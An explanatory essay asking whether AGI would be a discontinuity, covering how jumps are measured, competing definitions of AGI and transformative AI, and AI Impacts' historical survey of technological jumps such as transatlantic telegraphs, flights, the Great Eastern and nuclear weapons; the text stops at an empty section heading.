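# Would AGI be a discontinuity in the history of technology?

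## What a discontinuity is and what AGI is compared with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. OpenAI and other companies now explicitly aim to build it. Some people expect AGI to break with the history of technology, because AI would become far more capable almost overnight or the world economy would begin to grow many times faster. Others expect a powerful technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did. A sudden arrival would leave less time to plan and could give one company or government a large lead.

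A discontinuity occurs when a metric (the quantity being tracked) departs from its past trend by more than a stated threshold. Whether AGI would be a discontinuity can't be answered until someone specifies the metric, the trend and the threshold. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a discontinuity occurred if they track different metrics. For example, nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in past technologies, found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper. The bomb is therefore one of the sharpest discontinuities on record when measured by energy per kilogram, but may not be one when measured by cost.

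### Four things called a discontinuity

The plainest case is a jump, a sudden gain in the level of a metric, made in one step.

A growth-rate break is a lasting change in how fast a metric grows, and it can happen without any jump. If a metric has been gaining 2 units a year and starts to gain 10 a year when it reaches 100, then ten years later it is at 200 instead of 120. Arguments about AGI and the economy are mostly about this kind of discontinuity, since hardly anyone expects world output to double in a day.

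Growth can also be very fast and still continuous, if it follows a single curve that keeps getting steeper. In hyperbolic growth, the extreme case, the growth rate rises with the level reached, so the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each advance speeds up the next, have roughly this shape. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* does not strictly count such a loop as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but it says that a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it. So two people may expect the same events in the same months, even if one predicts a "sudden" AGI and the other denies any discontinuity.

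The word "discontinuity" is also used for the first appearance of a new kind of thing, when a metric goes from zero to one. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr scooter. The number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which was infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every invention does this. The first AGI system will trivially be a discontinuity in this sense, but the case is interesting only if some quantity that people care about starts high. The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, with no history of narrower ones before it, but people didn't value aeroplanes for their width. AI Impacts suggests looking for a broader metric that does have a history. If AGI had an entirely new trait that could transform the economy, then an older quantity, such as the ability to turn resources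 into profit, should jump too.

### Measuring a jump in years

How big is a jump? AI Impacts states the size in years of progress, meaning the extra years that the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same level. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation, which for a steady yearly gain is:

years of progress = (new level − old level) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

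Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 152 in one year. If it had been gaining 2 units a year, the 52-unit rise equals 26 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the year that passed makes the jump 25 years. If the metric had instead been growing by 2% a year, going from 100 to 152 would have taken ln(1.52) ÷ ln(1.02), or about 21 years, so the jump is about 20 years.

Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has a jump of zero, since it has only returned to its trend. The measure captures how far a development runs ahead of expectation, not how abrupt the change felt.

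AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so the toy metric made a moderate jump by either calculation. It also calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the new point lies clearly outside every plausible extrapolation of the earlier data. When those data are sparse or scattered, even a 25-year jump should not be very surprising.

### The choices behind a verdict

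The shape of the baseline can change the size of a jump by more than the drop from 25 years to 20. If the toy metric follows a hyperbolic curve, where the yearly gain is proportional to the square of the level and again equals 2 units at 100, it climbs from 100 to 152 in about 17 years, so the jump shrinks to 16 years. The curve also goes to infinity after 50 years, so no jump from 100 could count as large, whatever its size in units. In real data, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it used linear or exponential baselines, and none when it used a hyperbolic one. Someone who thinks that progress in general is hyperbolic will therefore find few discontinuities in the past, and will be less inclined to call a future acceleration a break.

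The spacing of the data also affects whether a change counts as a jump. If the metric that switched from 2 units a year to 10 is measured yearly, its first year at the new pace is a jump of only 4 years, which is under the threshold. If it is measured once a decade, the first ten years at the new pace add 100 units, or 50 years of progress at the old pace, and register as a jump of 40 years. Records from the distant past often have gaps of decades or centuries, so a change in growth rate can easily look like a jump in them.

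Whether a technology shows a discontinuity also depends on the metric. AI Impacts sorts metrics into features (one good characteristic, such as the size of a ship), performance proxies (roughly what the effort was meant to achieve, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day) and value proxies (roughly what the result was worth overall, such as the real price of books). In its sample, features jumped more often than the broader measures. A contrived enough metric can show a jump in almost anything. As an example of a metric not worth studying, AI Impacts gives weekly seltzer deliveries from one shop to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered that the shop was cheapest. For AI, a score on a particular exam is close to a feature, the ability to do a whole job is closer to performance, and output or well-being is closer to value. A jump in exam scores is weak evidence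 of a jump in performance or value.

The last choice is what to put on the horizontal axis. Most histories of technology use calendar time, but one can also plot progress against inputs: compute (the computing power that goes into AI), data and research effort. Suppose an AI capability gains 2 units for each unit of research effort, and human researchers supply one unit of effort a year. Then AI systems take over the research and supply 26 units of effort in a single year, which raises the capability from 100 to 152. This is the 25-year jump from before when plotted against calendar time, but the new point lies exactly on the old line when plotted against research effort. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. It makes no such assumption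 about calendar time, and accepts that automated research could well produce a large jump on that axis. Calendar time is more useful to a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare, while inputs are more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether safety tests on today's models will carry over to slightly larger ones.

Some proposals bundle several of these choices together. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers five tests for a change of regime:

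- whether simple scaling models still predict AI performance
- whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still keep harm in check
- whether compute, energy and data still limit progress
- whether labor markets, schools and the law adapt within years or buckle within months

Only the test of prediction measures departure from a trend. The others measure control, scarcity and the speed of institutions. They could easily give different results, so it seems better to report them separately than to add them up.

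### What counts as AGI

AGI is at least as loose a term as discontinuity. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines a conversation among three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works just like a human brain, including consciousness.

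In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three families. One defines AGI by its impact on the world, as OpenAI's charter does with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more fundamental: outperforming people at their jobs is a fact about the world, not about an AI system. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the system can determine.

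Other definitions are based on a system's internal workings: whether it understands cause and effect, plans, and learns new skills as people do. These properties are hard to observe, so researchers test behavior instead, as Alan Turing did in 1950 when he proposed judging a machine by its conversation. But a system can pass such a test without having the human-like workings the test was meant to detect.

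The third and most common family of definitions is based on behavior on tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult and adapts psychologists' tests of human ability to check for them. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality on separate scales, which helps classify systems like the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else. Critics usually object that developers can train a system for the tests without making it much more useful.

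The AI researcher François Chollet's definition does not fit neatly into any of the three. He takes intelligence to be the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which sounds like a claim about inner workings, but he measures it with puzzles. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the fair point in favor of such definitions that speed of adaptation is a single quantity one can track, whereas a definition based on doing everything people do needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

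These differences showed up in public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes two researchers who date AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first large language models, because they were already general, though not yet very intelligent. Joscha Bach thinks that AGI is still missing, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

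In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) systematically tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared it with five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological testing, skill acquisition and levels of capability did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor. He did all the scoring himself, and models have improved a great deal since, so the individual results are dated, but the disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss. It also appears in forecasts. In an older expert survey that he cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for full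 automation of labor.

The choice of a family of definitions determines when to look for a break and which data to examine. If AGI arrived with the first language models, any jump is already in the data. If AGI must be able to do most economically valuable work, the relevant data are economic and the jump may lie ahead. The families also differ in how much historical data they provide for extrapolation. Estimates of economic output go back thousands of years, while most AI benchmarks go back only a few, and there is no time series for understanding.

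### Transformative AI

One response to this confusion is to judge AI only by how much it changes the world, not by whether it resembles a human mind. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The term is mostly looser than AGI, since an AI that could only speed up science might qualify while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

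The bar for impact, however, is very high. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Karnofsky's post, later complained that most readers took the phrase to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is usually a far smaller change. Open Philanthropy meant a shift bigger than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war, judged by long-run measures of human well-being and empowerment.

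Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split "transformative AI" into three levels because they thought the single label covered too much. All three levels require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity is hard to reverse because removing it now would probably kill a great many people, and nuclear weapons are hard to reverse because people cannot unlearn how to build them. The levels also depend on how broad and how extreme the change is, since even the QWERTY keyboard layout is locked in.

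| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society; a pervasive rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As above, with radical changes in the metrics of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

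The middle row corresponds to what economists call general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and eventually have many uses and spillover effects.

The levels rank how deep, wide and lasting a change is, but they don't measure discontinuity, because a deep change can come slowly. Nuclear weapons are on the lowest level, although they made a huge jump in explosive power. The industrial revolution is on the highest, although annual growth during it averaged below 3%, as AI Snake Oil points out; it stood out because the growth kept going. The bottom row of the table is also mismatched, because it compares a single technology with whole revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology had ever caused change on that scale, and clusters of technologies seem to have done it together. They suggest that AI may be less like one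 invention than like a method that produces a cluster of them. If so, AI should be compared with steam, coal and factories together rather than with the steam engine alone.

Defining AI by its impact makes claims about that impact circular. If transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, then "transformative AI would be as big a change as the industrial revolution" is true by definition. Whether anyone will build such AI remains an open question. Definitions of AGI that mention economic effects have a milder form of the same problem. A system that did brilliantly on every test but changed little would not qualify as AGI, so it could not count as evidence against the claim that AGI transforms economies.

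Defining the technology by what it can do avoids this problem, because its effects are left to be discovered. *A Definition of AGI* does this, and states that it does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. Karnofsky's more detailed second definition does so in part. One of its alternative conditions is AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. This condition refers to ability and cost, not to what employers go on to do, so it leaves open how large the resulting change would be. Karnofsky thought that AI of this kind would quite likely bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, but he said that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

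## Jumps in 38 technologies, and the record for crossing the Atlantic

Between 2015 and 2020, the research project AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of 38 technological metrics, ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers wanted a base rate because, if technologies often jump, a forecast that AI will jump needs less evidence specific to AI.

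AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with sharp bends. The project also offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers then looked for metrics with usable data, and left around fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

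For each new record in a metric, the researchers estimated how fast progress had been up to then. They assumed a steady yearly gain or a steady percentage growth unless the data clearly had another shape, and they leaned towards percentage growth in ambiguous cases. They revised this baseline slowly as the history unfolded, so they did not expect a much faster pace after a single jump but started a new trend after two in a row. They measured each record against this baseline in years of progress and applied the 10-year and 100-year thresholds. A researcher judged whether each jump was robust, without using a formula.

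### Telegraph cables

Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest steamships took about nine days. That August a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland carried the first transatlantic telegrams. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress for a 140-character message. The cable failed within weeks, and the next working one, in 1866, brought a further jump of 1,335 years. The second figure looks odd, since telegrams had already crossed the ocean. It is probably that large partly because the researchers revised their baseline slowly, and did not expect another jump after only one.

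The first cable, in 1858, was very slow. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to transmit and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10, partly because the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. At the Queen's pace of about six words an hour, 140 characters (some 25 words) would take about four hours, far less than the nine days by ship. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the survey, that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. At Buchanan's pace, the break-even length would be about 3,200 words.

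AI Impacts says it chose 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily". The choice is defensible, because the price of cotton or the news of a battle fits into a few words, but the jump depends on it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader metric, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since noted that this analysis contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to change the conclusion.

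### Planes and missiles

AI Impacts also asked how fast a military payload could have crossed the Atlantic, whether or not anyone sent one. Before 1957 the top speed was the same as for passengers, because the fastest craft always had a crew. The data on steamships are good because liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing in regular service.

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the record liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts this as 351 years of progress. The next large jump came in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts estimates its speed at around 10,000 knots, compared with 288 for the Lockheed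 Constellation, a record-setting plane of 1945. That makes the jump around 500 years of progress. The missile's speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion that the jump was large. The jump would be smaller than a century only if the missile's horizontal speed was below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Some jumps in these records have no technological cause. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was so much faster than his first that it counts as a jump of 1,465 years. AI Impacts attributes this to chance, the crew's experience, and the fact that Columbus intended to reach his destination only on the second trip. It does not include the voyage in its list of large robust jumps.

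### How steady progress can produce a jump

Planes got faster steadily before and after 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no jump of more than ten years' progress in aircraft speed from 1903 until 1956, with records rising by about 16 miles per hour a year on average. Liners also improved steadily. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent investigation of some of the same trends, finds no jumps in liners' crossing times between 1833 and 1952, and AI Impacts found only one borderline case, the steamship *Oregon* in 1884.

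The crossing record jumped because planes were already much faster than ships by the time they could fly across the Atlantic. The crossing required a nonstop flight of about 1,600 miles, and the first planes managed only hundreds of feet. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of 30 miles per hour, which the record liner averaged across the ocean by 1909. Grace therefore estimates that a Wright Flyer with enough range would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Planes took 16 years to gain that range, and their speed advantage over ships grew during that time.

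A simple model shows how the size of the jump depends on the delay. Suppose that planes and ships start at the same speed, that ships gain *s* knots a year and planes gain *p*, and that planes can't cross the ocean until *T* years later. On the day they first cross, planes lead by (*p* − *s*) × *T* knots, and ships would have needed this long to close the gap:

jump in years = (*p* − *s*) × *T* ÷ *s*

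With round numbers close to the real ones (ships gaining a quarter of a knot a year, planes gaining 5, and a delay of 16 years), the jump is 304 years, not far from the measured 351. The jump was due to the range requirement. If planes had been able to cross from the start, *T* would be zero, and the record would have begun to rise twenty times faster in 1903 without jumping.

A ballistic missile must be launched very fast to cross the Atlantic, because it coasts without power for most of its flight. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its maximum range is *v*² ÷ *g*, where *v* is the launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which in the late 1950s was already hundreds of years ahead of the trend, so any missile able to cross then would have made a large jump. Planes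 might have reached such speeds first, but the jump became inevitable once rockets were improving faster than planes and would soon be able to cross.

Grace concludes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Sempere is more doubtful. The record for travelling round the world passed from ships and trains to planes and then to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft, and he argues that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. These claims are compatible. The current record holder's trend doesn't help forecasters predict a jump, but the challenger's can, if they know which challenger to watch and what it must achieve to qualify. The date may still depend on other things, such as a prize or a war. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic but suspended it during the First World War, and Alcock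 and Brown crossed within a year of the armistice.

### Results across the 38 trends

Ten events produced large robust jumps in at least one metric.

| Event | Metric | Jump in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
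| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed of passengers and payloads | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
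| R-7 missile, 1957 | Crossing speed of payloads | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, caused by 63 events. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump, and twelve had a large robust one. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps.

The average trend had a large robust jump at a rate of about 0.1% a year, or a chance of roughly 10% in a century. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of only about 0.02%, but thousands of early years with poor data weigh heavily in that figure. Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and about 14% of total progress. Because jumps were rare in any given year but produced a fair share of the progress, Grace may have had reason to write in 2020 that they were more common than she had thought,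 while AI Impacts elsewhere calls their base rate "extremely low".

Metrics of product features jumped most often. These 16 metrics averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 in the survey averaged 0.7. The six metrics that tracked a product's overall performance had two jumps in total, neither of them large. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, shows how a feature can leap ahead of performance. It fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about 1 mile. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. It was meant to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

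Fifteen trends also had a growth-rate break, and in 14 of them at least one break coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year from about the time of the 1987 jump. If the link is real, a jump is a warning that faster progress will follow. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. Widely spaced data may account for part of it. The Atlantic model also predicts part of it, because a challenger that was improving quickly before it qualified will probably keep doing so. But some jumps were followed by long periods without progress. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

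### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship launched in 1858 with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. It was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ended up laying telegraph cables, including the 1866 cable.

AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The comparison has some basis, because three years earlier the world's largest ship was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. On an exponential baseline, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the jump at 416 years by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years by weight.

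Against the hyperbolic baseline, the warships show no jumps, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks to 11 years by tonnage and 13 by weight. The tonnage jump could hardly have been larger, because the fitted curve goes to infinity in about 1869, 11 years after the launch. Ships did not become infinitely large, which counts against using the curve to predict ship size.

Later ships provide another check on the size of the jump. Sempere notes that no passenger ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899, 41 years later, and its gross tonnage remained a record until 1901. The ship was therefore about four decades ahead of its successors, far less than the 400 years implied by exponential growth and far more than the 11 implied by the hyperbola. This comparison can't replace the original measure, though, because it depends on what shipbuilders did later rather than on what people could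 have expected in 1858.

### How far to trust the base rate

The researchers went looking for jumps, which is the survey's most obvious flaw because it raises the base rate. AI Impacts says its figures are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Overlapping metrics also raise the rate. The three metrics for crossing the Atlantic supplied four of the ten events in the table, and the 1919 flight counts in both the passenger and payload trends, which share nearly all their data.

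Thin data can bias the results either way. If a record is missing, steady progress looks like a jump when the next known record arrives. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts thinks could easily reflect ignorance of earlier machines. The researchers probably also missed some real jumps, because they left out points with too little history behind them, did not look for jumps in Atlantic crossings between 1493 and 1841, and covered only part of the history of many other trends. Gaps in the records may therefore have inflated the count of 88, and the stricter count of ten events may leave out real jumps that were poorly documented.

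The results also depend on which curve the researchers judge to be right, and not only for the *Great Eastern*. In Sempere's data on travel round the world, the first circumnavigation by plane, in 1931, was a jump of 11 years measured by days saved, but 40.5 years measured by proportional reduction in travel time. For Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are 1 year and 27.5 years. Proportional reduction seems the better measure here, since a trend that removes a fixed number of days each year will eventually predict negative travel times.

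Measuring jumps in calendar years creates a different bias by making them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A 100-year jump multiplies a metric by 2.7 if it grows by 1% a year, but by about 400 trillion if it grows by 40% a year. A rapidly improving technology could therefore make a huge advance and still fall far short of the threshold for a large jump.

Starting from a list that nobody compiled with jumps in mind reduces the selection problem. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called the jumps in 12 of the 50 (24%) big. Guessing that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump, and about 0.1%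 a year. This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the guess of one third and on one person's quick verdicts.

Sempere also thought the robustness requirement excluded too many real cases. He was surprised that AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts left it out because prices had dropped by a similar amount not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, and because the data were too uncertain to settle the matter.

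A researcher from AI Impacts replied to Sempere's post that the two surveys measured different things. AI Impacts had found a large robust jump in 32% of its trends, but it had first screened out weaker candidates, while Sempere had started from an unscreened list. The researcher also suspected that broad fields such as robotics were more likely to contain a jump because they include many technologies, so the rate for a single technology would be lower. Sempere then divided his list into broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. This counts against the researcher's suspicion, though the groups are small and Sempere classified the entries himself.

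Another commenter rejected the exercise, arguing that enough archival work and hindsight can make almost any development look continuous. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change came too suddenly for the people and governments who had to respond to it. Sempere answered that he had not been looking for smooth curves, and that if he had, his 12 big cases would be a minimum. The objection is stronger against claims that something was continuous than against the jumps in the table. An aircraft engineer in 1918 might have expected planes to overtake ships on the Atlantic within a year or two, but a shipowner who followed only the Blue Riband would have had no reason to.

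## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. The Atlantic records jumped because planes and rockets had been improving for years before they could compete, but nobody built a weak nuclear weapon before the United States built powerful ones in 1945.

### Power by weight

Explosives can be compared by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the power of one kilogram of the explosive. Grace recounts that chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500.

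On an exponential baseline, going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so relative effectiveness had been doubling about every 500 years. The jump is then:

doublings = log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1

years of progress = 11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600

This is close to the 6,000 years that Grace (2015) first published. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* now puts the jump at about 7,000 years. A doubling time of 630 years instead of 500 would explain the difference.

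On a linear baseline, explosives had been gaining 1.5 units per thousand years, so a gain of 4,498 units would have taken about three million years. The two ordinary baselines therefore give jumps that differ by a factor of more than 500, but both are far above the 100-year threshold for a large jump. The jump is still large on a hyperbolic baseline, which reduced the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years to 11. A hyperbola through the same two early points goes to infinity 333 years after 1945, so the jump is about 333 years.

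The figure of 4,500 is for Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and includes the weight of the whole bomb, whereas the figures for older explosives cover only the explosive material. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Toby Ord, 2022) estimates that plutonium alone was about two million times as powerful as the best earlier explosive. Using that ratio would raise the jump on the exponential baseline to more than 10,000 years.

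After the jump, explosive power per unit of weight grew faster than it had before. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were five million times as powerful as TNT by weight (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). That is ten more doublings in 15 years, or one every year and a half.

### Power by cost

Armies also care how much an explosion costs, and on this metric AI Impacts found no clear jump. Its estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

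| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more Fat Man, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The evidence on cost is thin. The estimate for one more Fat Man comes from an anecdote in which the pilot, asked before take-off what his bomb cost, answered "About $25 million". Uranium bombs seem to have been much more expensive. Ord's estimate of $97 million for a 13-kiloton bomb is about six times as much per ton as the pilot's figure. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out bomb casings and fuses. AI Impacts also has no long price series for explosives, so it can't calculate how many years of earlier progress the jump equalled. The 2013 figure suggests that nuclear explosions eventually became far cheaper, but it is very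 approximate, and some of the planned weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

Including the cost of delivery could change whether nuclear weapons count as a discontinuity, because a nuclear attack needed one bomber while a conventional raid needed hundreds. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly compared the cost per death. He found that the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing, even with the whole development cost included, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. If he is right, the cost per death, a measure closer to what the generals wanted, fell very fast, though not in a single step.

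The atomic bomb did not clearly increase the number of people killed in a single raid. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day. Ord's figures for Hiroshima are 70,000 immediate deaths and 140,000 in total within five months.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers why cost might change more smoothly than power by weight. One explanation is that if people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, they will usually find many small ones. Another is that people tend to start a project as soon as it becomes worth the money, when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. The second explanation seems to fit the similar costs of TNT and early nuclear bombs, but it doesn't fit the history. Until shortly before the bomb project, most physicists did not think a nuclear bomb was possible, so nobody had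 considered one and rejected it as slightly too expensive.

### Four proposed causes

The most obvious cause of the jump in explosive power is a new source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, whereas nuclear weapons release it from inside the nucleus. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy stored per kilogram in various materials. Hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, holds 142 megajoules. Decaying tritium, the weakest nuclear source, holds about 580,000, and uranium holds about 80 million. Nothing on the list falls between hydrogen and tritium, so engineers had no intermediate materials with which to improve explosives gradually.

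But a better source of energy may bring only a small improvement at first. Grace points out that the first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined cars were only a little faster. The first nuclear weapons could likewise have used their energy so inefficiently that they barely beat TNT.

The need for a critical mass helps explain why explosive power jumped with nuclear weapons instead of rising gradually. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, so the reaction grows exponentially. A bomb with half the necessary material would therefore produce no nuclear explosion.

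A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Impure plutonium can start reacting too early and blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Someone pointed out in reply that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its power by weight was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945. If not, nobody had a reason to build one first.

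Critical mass can explain only a small part of the jump. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Grace notes that if nuclear weapons had improved smoothly over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year.

Another proposed cause is the sudden rise in spending. According to Ord, the US programme spent about $15 million in its first three years of government support and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. At its peak in 1944, it used about 0.4% of US economic output and employed about 125,000 people. But the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of the war.

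The last proposed cause is that people recognised the possibility of nuclear weapons late. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but did not know of a reaction that would sustain one. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Italy was splitting uranium but believed it was making new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn identified fission in December 1938. After the news spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. By then the industrial economy was large enough to build a bomb. If physicists had understood fission in 1900, governments might have spent decades on small programmes before they could afford a large one.

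### Physics or industry

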